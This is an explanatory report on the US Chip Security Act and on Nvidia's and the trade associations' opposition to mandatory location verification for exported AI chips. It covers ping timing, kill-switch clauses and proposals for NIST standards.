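# Chipmaker and industry lobbying over mandatory location checks for AI chips

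## What the bills would require and how a chip's location is checked

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. The US government restricts the sale of AI chips abroad, especially to China. Since May 2025, Congress has considered bills, chiefly the Chip Security Act, that would also make companies check where the chips are after they leave the country. Nvidia and the main technology trade associations have opposed such a mandate.

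### Export controls and diversion

Export controls are the US rules on which goods companies may sell to whom and where. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them, and they have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. Companies need a BIS licence to export these chips, reexport them (ship them from one foreign country to another) or transfer them to someone else within the same country. They cannot presume that BIS will grant one, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The rules on which chips are permitted change over time. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), in late 2026 the US government still allowed Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, while Congress was preparing to bar the newer Blackwell generation by law.

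The official reason for the bills is mostly military. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that advanced AI chips already shape the fighting in Iran and Ukraine and bear on decisions about nuclear weapons. On that view, any chip that reaches the Chinese military is a loss. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, added a commercial reason, which was to protect American jobs and industry.

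A chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia or AMD designs the chip and pays a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make it. Server makers such as Dell or Super Micro install the chips in servers, often eight to a machine. They or a distributor then ship the servers to the data centre operator, which may be a large cloud company or a small firm that rents out computing power. The designer may never deal with the final buyer. This matters for any tracking law because the firm that could build a check into the chip is often not the firm that exports it, and is seldom the firm that keeps it in its data centre.

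Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. A seller can ship servers to the address on the licence with correct paperwork, and the buyer can then repack them and send them to China. BIS has no automatic way to detect this. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

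The proposed remedy is location verification, which means any method of checking where a chip is after export, from a site inspection to a signal the chip sends. It had become a leading idea for enforcing export controls by September 2026, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed the available methods in *Tracking AI Chips*.

### The bill as introduced

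Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447 in the House. The House print of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven original cosponsors. Including Huizenga, the sponsors are four Republicans and four Democrats.

The Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) identifies the chips it covers by export control classification number, the code under which the Commerce Department lists a controlled product. Code 3A090 is for advanced computing chips and 4A090 is for computers that contain them, so the bill covers whole servers as well as bare chips. It also covers two codes ending in ".z", which are for products listed under other headings that reach the same performance, and any successor codes.

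The bill's central provision would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that every covered product carry "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it was exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The techniques had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so Commerce could not have required technology that did not yet exist. The bill allowed software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or physical mechanisms.

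The same 180 days applied to a reporting duty. Anyone holding a licence or other authorisation would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location on the application, or had gone to a different user. They would also have to report credible information about tampering, including attempts to fool the location check.

The second stage proved more contentious. Within a year, Commerce was to study, with the Defense Department, what further mechanisms the chips should carry. These included workload verification (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce then had two years to require any mechanisms it found appropriate.

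The bill ordered only a study of methods for remotely modifying the functionality of smuggled chips, but its text included a path from study to requirement. The study had to assess whether such methods would slow the chips down or open new security holes. One of these methods could easily be a kill switch, which lets someone other than the user disable a device remotely, though the bill did not use that term. Another could be geofencing, which stops a device from working outside permitted places.

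The opening section of Cotton's bill also expressed the hope that verified chips would allow "increased flexibility in export controls", meaning exporters could make larger and faster shipments to more countries. The bill would have required Commerce to send Congress recommendations for allowing that flexibility.

### What the committee approved

The text changed considerably before the first vote. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, replaced the phrase "location verification" with a choice of methods. An amendment from late August, also among the House Rules Committee's papers (2025), extended the first deadline from 180 days to one year. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with both changes. The vote was 42–0, according to Bill Huizenga's office in *UNANIMOUS*.

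The committee changed the bill's central duty. Its text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires a mechanism that secures each exported chip and enables "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Cotton's bill would have had Commerce find out where a chip is. Under the committee's version, Commerce would only have to find out whether the chip has gone somewhere forbidden, which an in-person inspection can sometimes establish.

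Huizenga put forward a third version on 28 June 2026, as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the permitted methods in full:

- **Inspection:** periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
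- **Company attestation:** periodic signed statements by a firm that all its chips are accounted for. The firm must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that does, or satisfy Commerce that it is reliable.
- **Ping:** a timed exchange of signals between the chip and a "trusted landmark server".
- **Anything else** that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

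Destinations of concern are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. Commerce would choose among the methods and could require different ones for different regions and companies. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Frankfurt might only have to sign attestations, while a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia might have to let a server ping its chips. To use attestation, the American firm must keep continuous and secure control of the chips through repair and disposal, so a company that sells servers and gives up control of them could not use this method.

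Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, found a weakness in the inspection option. "Periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, and an operator with notice can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Commerce could write short-notice inspections into its rules, but the wording doesn't require it to.

The three versions differ most in their deadlines and in how much they leave to Commerce.

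| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's NDAA text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Limit on that requirement | "Feasible and appropriate" techniques | The same, and "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same techniques, and only as far as Commerce's own prior report recommends |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Final rule must include a duty to report failed checks | Final rule "may include" such a duty |
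| Study of stronger mechanisms due | One year | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them within two years | It may require them within two years | It may require them within two years |

Rehman points out that stronger mechanisms might arrive four years after enactment on the later timetable, compared with three years under Cotton's bill. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

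Although other changes weakened the bill, the committee strengthened its reporting requirement. Cotton's version required a company to report when it learned of a problem. The committee's version would require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was still legitimate, after a reasonable time to investigate the fault. A seller would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding, even if it didn't know what had happened to it. The June text lets Commerce drop this requirement, which makes it the weakest of the three versions on the point that probably matters most for catching smugglers.

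The best-known addition in the June text is a clause on kill switches. Under that clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the product. The June text also removes workload verification and the line about modifying illicitly acquired chips from the list of things to study.

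The clause means that the act would not require kill switches, but it does not ban them. It is a rule of construction, an instruction to courts and officials on how to read the law. It does not take away whatever power Commerce has under older export control law, and a neighbouring clause expressly preserves that enforcement power. Supporters nevertheless describe the clause as a ban. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes the kill-switch wording in *The Chip Security Act* and concludes that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text does not contain the word "spyware" or "backdoor", which means a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. The closest wording is the cybersecurity phrase.

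Under the June text, Commerce also could not use the act to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it could require only checks done through software or firmware. The duties would not apply to companies that only fabricate chips designed by others, such as TSMC. Chips for uses outside data centres would be exempt, as would all chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive any requirement if it found, among other things, an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

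In return, Commerce could keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and could demand the necessary information from nearly everyone who handles one, from designer to distributor. Cotton's bill also allowed a register, but Commerce could demand information only from licence holders. The Congressional Budget Office, looking at the committee's version, expected companies to have this information readily available. It estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

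### How a ping limits where a chip can be

*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes options that include inspection, company attestation and a ping, which is the toughest. In a ping, a server elsewhere measures how long the chip takes to reply and uses that time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The chip doesn't need a satellite receiver or any record of its own location, although people often describe the ping as the chip reporting where it is.

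1. Before the chip ships, its maker stores a secret cryptographic key inside it, different for every chip, and records the matching public key. The chip can sign a message with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but cannot forge one.
2. A landmark server, whose position the verifier already knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back at once.
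4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied. The random number shows that it replied just now, since a recording of an earlier answer would contain the wrong number.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

(The signed reply is an attestation in the computing sense: a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or state. It has nothing to do with the company attestation above, which is a statement by a firm.)

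The last step rests on physics. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the clock measures the journey out and back, so

maximum distance = reply time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km through fibre in that time, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, but even at that speed the chip would have to be within 1,500 km.

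A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 4,000 km, so the chip could be in Shenzhen or in the building next to the server. The delay may be due to distance, network congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy chip. The sensible procedure is to ping many times and keep the fastest reply, because one fast reply proves the chip is near the server even if all the others are slow.

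A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which only makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. An ordinary computer in Singapore cannot answer in the chip's place because it lacks the secret key needed to sign the number, and forwarding the number to the real chip in Shenzhen would add back the 26-millisecond delay. The check works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip and the chip can reach the outside network. It cannot do so in an air-gapped data centre, which its operator keeps off the internet.

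The server also has to be close enough to the chip for the circle to exclude China. This is easy from Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that the chip had crossed it.

A successful ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it. If a Chinese company rents computing power over the internet from a data centre in Singapore, the chip stays at its licensed location and passes every check. Congress has taken up that problem separately, in language that Faisal describes as part of the AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill on chip sales to China.

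Unlike a kill switch or geofence, a ping does not stop a chip from working. Under the committee's version, a chip that failed its checks would keep working while its seller investigated and, if the doubt remained, informed BIS.

### The bill in early December 2026

By then the bills depended on the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A push to add three China-focused export control measures to it was under way by July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. In November House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for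 the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Senate had referred Cotton's bill to his committee in May 2025. Faisal reported a day later that Scott's had been the last approval outstanding, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Faisal described the Chip Security Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the bill apparently still allowed a choice of methods. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

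## Nvidia's argument against backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the company's main public argument in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, three months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, and Reber assured customers that there were none. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, he also seemed to be answering American lawmakers who wanted chips that would not start up in the wrong hands.

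Reber objects to controls that could remotely disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. He doesn't mention the bill or location checks, but opponents of the bill have made much the same argument against location verification, and supporters have responded to it.

### Why a kill switch would be dangerous

Engineers protect important systems with "defence in depth", which means layering safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A kill switch defeats this purpose because it works only if it overrides everything else on the chip, so anyone who gains control of it bypasses every other safeguard. Reber lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that run on Nvidia's GPUs and might stop if a kill switch were triggered.

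Reber's argument is stronger than he makes it. A switch that the chip's owner could block would be useless against smuggling, because the owner may be the smuggler. The designer therefore has to put the switch beyond the owner's control, which means an honest owner, such as a hospital, can't secure it.

Reber expects attackers to find any such control and calls it a gift to them. A hostile government could buy a few chips, take them apart and spend years looking for a way to trigger the switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. Someone who found a weakness in a smuggled chip could therefore use it against an American military computer.

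Hardware flaws are also harder to repair than software flaws, because a company can't rewire a chip it has already sold. Reber calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw. He mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, as cases where governments and industry rushed to remove a danger. Those flaws support his point only in part, because companies limited most of the damage with software and firmware updates, some of which slowed the machines down, and then changed the hardware in later chips.

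Reber also says that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them, and that nobody questioned this until recently. He cites no statute, and a 1994 law complicates that account. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act made phone companies build the capacity for wiretaps into their networks. Still, that law may support his case against backdoors better than anything he cites. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency reported that Chinese hackers inside American phone networks had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

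Reber goes too far when he says in a heading that single-point controls are "always" a bad idea. Nvidia's own data-centre chips load only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and a thief who stole the signing key could pass off malicious firmware as genuine. Customers accept this risk because signing protects them from many more attacks than it enables, and because they normally decide when to install an update. With a kill switch, the owner would bear the risk for somebody else's benefit.

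### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed to encrypt phone calls and data and the government announced in 1993. It used key escrow, in which the government kept a copy of every chip's secret key. Two agencies each held one half of every key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained that call's key in a form that only the government could unlock. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had checked this block.

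In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that this check was too weak. It relied on a checksum, a short number calculated from other data, that was only 16 bits long and so had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until a chip accepted one, and then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't unlock.

Blaze's attack let users keep the strong encryption while blocking police access. It did not let strangers listen in, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as having allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

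This makes Clipper an awkward precedent for Nvidia. It shows that a mandated-access scheme can have a basic flaw even when the NSA designs it, but the equivalent flaw in a location check would let a smuggler fake a valid reply. That would weaken export controls without harming the hospital.

By the Center's account, only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and the programme lost its support in the Clinton administration and Congress. Reber says the mere existence of the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The comparison probably fits best here, since a foreign buyer might distrust a tracked chip however well the tracking works.

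The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison to the Clipper chip. It argues that a ping needs only a software update, not new hardware as Clipper did, and reveals nothing about what a chip is computing, whereas Clipper was meant to expose the content of calls. It also says the process would be transparent, unlike Clipper's secret algorithms, with companies running the checks and telling the government only about problems.

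The point about content is good, but the assurance about who runs the checks is weaker. The June 2026 amendment in the House Rules Committee's papers would let Commerce verify a chip's location itself, in any way it thought appropriate. The text doesn't guarantee that companies would do the checking, though they might well end up doing nearly all of it.

### How much of the argument applies to the bill

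Reber rejects a comparison that supporters of chip controls sometimes make with phones, which their owners can locate or wipe remotely. He says those phone features are optional software that the user controls, whereas a kill switch is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He is objecting to who holds the control, and not only to how much it can do, since remote wiping can also destroy everything on a phone.

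A ping required by law would be somewhere between these cases. It could be ordinary software, customers would know about it, and it couldn't stop the chip, but it wouldn't be optional. When the CAIS Action Fund quotes Reber's sentence about user-controlled software against Nvidia, it leaves out the word "optional", which is where a legally required ping differs from the software Reber described. Nvidia has since made that distinction harder to defend. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its own location-reporting software.

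Reber's premises bear very differently on the things that Congress has discussed:

| Premise | Remote disabling | Signed, timed reply | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control can bring down the system | Yes. A stolen key or forged command could stop many chips | Mostly no. The check could fail, but the chips would keep working | No. It adds nothing to the chip |
| Attackers will look for a way in | Yes, especially hostile governments | Yes, especially smugglers who want to fake a location | Smugglers may deceive or bribe an inspector |
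| A flaw would be hard to repair | Yes, if the control is in the silicon | Not usually, if the check is in software. A leaked hardware key is the exception | No |
| The law would create a vulnerability | Yes | To some degree, since it would require extra code | Not in the chip |

Nvidia's argument is strong when applied to remote disabling. A kill switch in firmware would be easier to patch than one in silicon, but it would still let an outsider disable somebody's working computer.

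A signed reply is much less dangerous than a backdoor or kill switch. An attacker who forged the server's message could make the chip sign a number, but that wouldn't halt a calculation or reveal its data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that a timed reply also doesn't give an exact location. The CAIS Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles. At the speed of signals in fibre, that precision requires a reply within about 0.8 milliseconds, which is possible only if the server is nearby.

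Even a rough location could be sensitive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that foreign hackers might obtain the locations of chips in government and military systems. BIS would learn little from a successful ping, since the licence application already names the place where the chip should be, but a foreign spy might learn more. The June text's exemption for chips inside the United States would reduce this risk, but chips in allied governments' data centres abroad would still be exposed to it.

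If a flaw let someone copy the secret keys that sign the chips' replies, a software update might fix the flaw but couldn't make the copied keys secret again. That would be a hardware problem of the kind Reber describes, but the bill wouldn't be the cause. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. Customers already use such keys for attestation in the computing sense.

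Nvidia could agree with every premise in Reber's post and still accept a law that relied on inspections and company attestations. An inspector can count servers and read serial numbers without changing a chip, and a company attestation adds no code to the chip. Inspections do carry some risk because they bring a stranger into a secure building, but Nvidia evidently thinks that risk is manageable, since it promised in the same November announcement to continue its own checks at customers' sites.

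### What supporters say about the text

Supporters reply that the bill doesn't require a kill switch, which is a fair answer to the claim that it would put one in every exported chip. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that urged members of Congress to vote for the committee's version, described that version's rule of construction as ensuring that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. But "ensuring" is too strong for the June wording, which doesn't ban kill switches.

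A U.S. congressional draft dated 15 July 2025, the month before Reber's post, already contained an early form of the clause. Cotton's original bill had no such clause, and the study it ordered could have led to a requirement for remote controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded from the study requirement that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. That worry was reasonable under the original text, although the Center left out the decision that Commerce would first have had to make. The worry has much less support in the later versions.

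One small change weakened the bill's cybersecurity protection. Under the July draft, nothing in the act would direct Commerce to require mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026 the phrase had become "meaningfully undermine". The drafters may have only wanted to stop companies from objecting to harmless new code. But the added word implies that a permitted mechanism might weaken security slightly, and nobody has yet defined "meaningfully".

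The June text requires Commerce to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risk only when it develops the later, "enhanced" mechanisms. For the first round of requirements, Commerce must consult security experts and use their feedback to keep the mechanisms in line with best practice.

### Extra code and later laws

Nvidia could make a better argument than any in Reber's post. It could concede that a ping is not a kill switch but object that the ping requires a program that exchanges messages with an outside server, on a machine that may be doing sensitive work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that attackers could get in through the location mechanism and disrupt or disable the chips.

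This could happen even if the idea of a timed reply is sound. The program has to interpret messages from outside, and if it mishandles a malformed one, an attacker may be able to make it run their own commands. The damage depends on what else the program can access. An attacker could take control of the whole server through a program with administrator rights, but would gain very little from one that can only request a signature.

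A location-check program is less dangerous if it contacts a known landmark server itself, instead of waiting for strangers to contact it, and ignores messages that the server hasn't signed. The CAIS Action Fund argues that pings would use secure channels that Nvidia's attestation services already rely on. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs a small program on customers' servers and uses communication delays to estimate where the chips are, so Nvidia plainly doesn't regard all such software as reckless. Neither Reber nor the Center estimates how much risk one more program would add.

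A legal mandate makes it harder for customers to remove flawed location software, and good design can't entirely solve that problem. If researchers find a serious security hole, a customer who installed the software voluntarily can delete it immediately. But if the law requires a working ping, deleting the software makes the chip fail its check, so the customer has to choose between keeping a known hole and risking a report to BIS. The committee's version would ease this by allowing a reasonable time for repairs before anyone had to report. A customer who didn't trust the repaired software would still have to keep it, unless Commerce accepted an inspection instead.

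Nvidia can also argue that Congress won't stop at location checks, because a sponsor of the bill has said what he wants to do next. Without that kind of evidence, the argument is often weak, since almost any law could lead to a worse one.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. In May 2025, just before the act was introduced, he described plans for his own bill in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). His bill would have ordered regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from booting up. The Chip Security Act took up tracking but did not require a boot lock. Foster kept the idea, and in November 2026 Newsroom America reported that he intended to introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require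 licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect.

A licence to operate comes very close to what Reber warned about, because whoever issues the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, without sending it any command. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes such a design from a January 2024 report by RAND, a research organisation. Each licence would allow a chip to do a limited amount of processing, after which the user would need a new one. An attacker might be able to disable the chips without breaking into them, by stopping the office that issues renewals from working until the existing licences ran out.

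A location law would supply some of what Foster needs. Commerce could have a register of exported chips and their users, and companies would have procedures for dealing with chips that failed a check. If Commerce chose pings, there would also be a working way to confirm each chip's identity. But a large part would still be missing, which is firmware that refuses to run without a valid licence. Reuters reported that such a boot lock would be technically more complex than location verification, and the act would not require one because of its kill-switch clause.

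Foster's plan is good evidence that at least one sponsor wants to go further than location checks, but much weaker evidence that a location law would lead Congress to do so. Foster wanted both location checks and licences before the Chip Security Act existed. His colleagues adopted the checks and wrote a clause to reassure people about licences, and he would need a new majority to change that. A location law could even weaken his case for licences if the checks caught most smugglers.

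Congress could answer part of Nvidia's objection with a small change to the kill-switch clause, forbidding Commerce from requiring kill switches under this or any other export control law. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but Commerce could not override it by regulation.

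## Why trade associations want testing and standards before a law

The main technology trade associations object that Congress wants to require location checks before anyone has shown that they work, whereas Nvidia's security argument is about what a chip control might do. On 21 July 2025, a few weeks before Reber's post, seven associations sent a joint letter to Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They asked the committee to consider alternatives before voting on the Chip Security Act.

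The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents American chip companies, including Nvidia. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents large internet and computing companies, and TechNet calls itself a network of technology CEOs and senior executives. The other signatories were the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, the Cybersecurity Coalition, which represents security companies, and the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance (TTRA), which deals with trade rules. Few wireless companies export AI chips, so CTIA probably signed more out of solidarity with the industry than from technical knowledge.

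The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) did not sign the letter but opposed the bill separately in 2026. It represents 80 companies, from chip designers to AI labs, according to one of its senior vice presidents' testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). In an earlier letter on economic security, ITI (2025) said that it was driven by consensus and was giving its members' collective opinion, not any one company's position.

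### The order the associations proposed

The seven associations said they strongly opposed smuggling. They wanted Congress to first find out how large the problem is and whether location checks would address it. Chinese companies can get computing power without moving a chip. They can rent it over the internet or, according to press reports the associations cited, fly suitcases of hard drives to data centres abroad. The associations also wanted Congress to give the enforcement agencies more money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes measurement and security standards, would then lead a review of whether the technology works. Congress would require a technology by law only as a last resort.

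The associations reasonably want to know the size of the problem first, but BIS can't count diverted chips without some way to locate them. One way would be to inspect a random sample of buyers. If inspectors visited 300 randomly chosen buyers and found every chip in place, Congress could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of buyers had diverted theirs, assuming nobody had fooled the inspectors. The associations didn't propose a survey like this or any other way to measure the problem.

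The request for enforcement money is easier to support. According to Flynn, Congress had already raised BIS's budget by $44 million, and both the president's budget and a House spending bill proposed another $215 million for fiscal year 2027, an increase of about 90%. But BIS could easily afford location checks as well, since the Congressional Budget Office estimates that administering the bill would cost $12 million, not counting the cost to companies.

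### The objection to reporting duties

The associations also called the bill's notification and reporting requirements burdensome for licence holders. They didn't elaborate, but the original bill would have required licence holders to report "credible information" about diversion or tampering without defining "credible". A distributor that got a warranty claim from a company it had never heard of, or read a newspaper article that mentioned one of its customers, would have had to decide whether that was enough to report. Civil fines under export control law can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a cautious distributor would probably report everything and let BIS decide what mattered.

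A location ping wouldn't always show whether a chip had reached a prohibited user because, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, a server in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

Still, a seller gains little by informing on its own customer, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory. Supporters of the bill argued in FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) that BIS can't keep up with diversion unless technology lets companies detect it and the law makes them report it. The original duty was also too easy to avoid, because a company that never looked for diversion would have no credible information to report.

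The committee closed that gap by tying reports to failed checks, which created a heavier burden than the one the associations had complained about. If a company had 100,000 chips abroad and 0.5% of them failed a monthly check because of broken hardware or network faults, it would have 500 cases to investigate each month and would have to report any it couldn't resolve in a reasonable time.

Huizenga's June 2026 text, which is among the House Rules Committee's papers, moved back towards industry's position by letting Commerce leave this duty out. Before finalising any rule, Commerce would have to ask the public who should be subject to it, how companies should share information securely and how they should submit notifications. It would also have to explain how the rule would work in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data.

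### What a NIST review would involve

NIST doesn't regulate companies, and its standards are usually voluntary until a law or contract requires them. The associations praised its independence and wanted it to work openly with industry, academia and government, but they didn't set out a plan. Going by its usual practice, NIST would first decide which attackers a location check has to withstand, since a dishonest reseller is much easier to stop than an intelligence service that can take chips apart. It would then set targets, such as how many legitimate chips a check may wrongly flag and how many smuggled ones it may miss. Engineers would try the method in working data centres while outside researchers tried to defeat it, and NIST would publish a draft for comment.

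Developing tests and common standards would be useful. The associations warned that, without agreed standards, companies would build incompatible systems. A common standard could let the same landmark server check chips from Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers. Open testing also has a much better record than the secrecy behind the Clipper Chip. When NIST needed a new encryption standard in 1997, it invited designs from around the world and let cryptographers attack them in public. Two Belgians designed the winner, which governments and companies in many countries now use.

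A NIST label may not be very reassuring to foreign buyers who remember Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST approved in 2006. Cryptographers later suspected that it contained an NSA backdoor, but NIST withdrew its support only after the Snowden leaks of 2013.

In 2015 NIST published a proof of concept in which a server's security hardware stored a label giving the server's location, and cloud software used the label to decide where to run a customer's work. An administrator supplied the label, so the system would have helped a bank keep its data in the right country but wouldn't have caught a smuggler who entered a false one.

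How long a new review would take depends on how much NIST has to invent:

| NIST project | Began | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | February 2013 | February 2014 | One year |
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021 | January 2023 | Two years |
| Advanced Encryption Standard | January 1997 | November 2001 | Nearly five years |
| First post-quantum encryption standards | December 2016 | August 2024 | Nearly eight years |

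The two frameworks are guides to managing risk, and NIST had no new technology to test for them. The encryption standards took longer because cryptographers needed years to look for weaknesses. A standard for location checks would probably take a length of time between the two. The checks can use existing signature methods, so NIST wouldn't need to develop new cryptography, but it would need to test how well the timing works on real networks and how easily a smuggler could defeat it. A year seems enough for a feasibility study, and two or three years for a full standard.

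If Congress had ordered a one-year study when the associations asked for a review, it would have had the results before the NDAA negotiations of December 2026. But the associations proposed no deadline and didn't say what result would persuade them to accept a mandate. They wanted proof that the technology was secure and scalable, and they dismissed demonstrations in controlled settings as unrepresentative. It's hard to see who would have deployed location checks worldwide just to provide that proof, unless a company had its own reasons, as Nvidia later did.

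The associations also want testing earlier than necessary. An untested location check becomes a danger only when companies have to install it, so Congress could pass the law first and require testing before the rule takes effect. The risk for industry is that officials with a legal deadline may approve whatever method is available. A law can reduce that risk by letting them conclude that a method isn't ready.

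American regulators have at least once required a location technology before it was ready. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission ordered mobile phone companies to be able to locate emergency callers by October 2001. The large carriers missed the original schedule and the commission gave them more time, but they eventually built the systems. The industry was right that the deadline was unrealistic, but having one got the work done, as the regulator had expected. The precedent supports an early law more than an early installation date, because an insecure program on exported AI chips is more worrying than a late emergency-location system.

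### How far the bill moved towards the associations

The House Rules Committee's papers include a draft substitute for the bill, dated six days before the associations' letter, that already let Commerce accept inspections or signed company statements instead of pings. The associations thanked the committee for consulting industry but didn't mention the draft. They complained that the legislation relied on every data centre having a reliable internet connection. This is a fair criticism of the May text but not of the draft, because an inspector can visit a data centre with no internet connection.

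Supporters argue that this choice of methods answers the objection about untested technology. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says that companies could choose the method that suits them, but at least under the June text, Commerce would choose. The main point is still sound, because auditors have long counted equipment and can compare serial numbers with a list without a NIST standard. Commerce could begin with inspections and hold back pings until they had been tested, whereas the associations' plan would delay both.

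The supporters' other reply, that the bill would phase in its requirements, was weak for the version Cotton introduced. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill put the mandate before a feasibility assessment, which covered only additional mechanisms. The associations wanted the opposite order. Commerce would have had only six months to decide which techniques were already feasible and write the rule.

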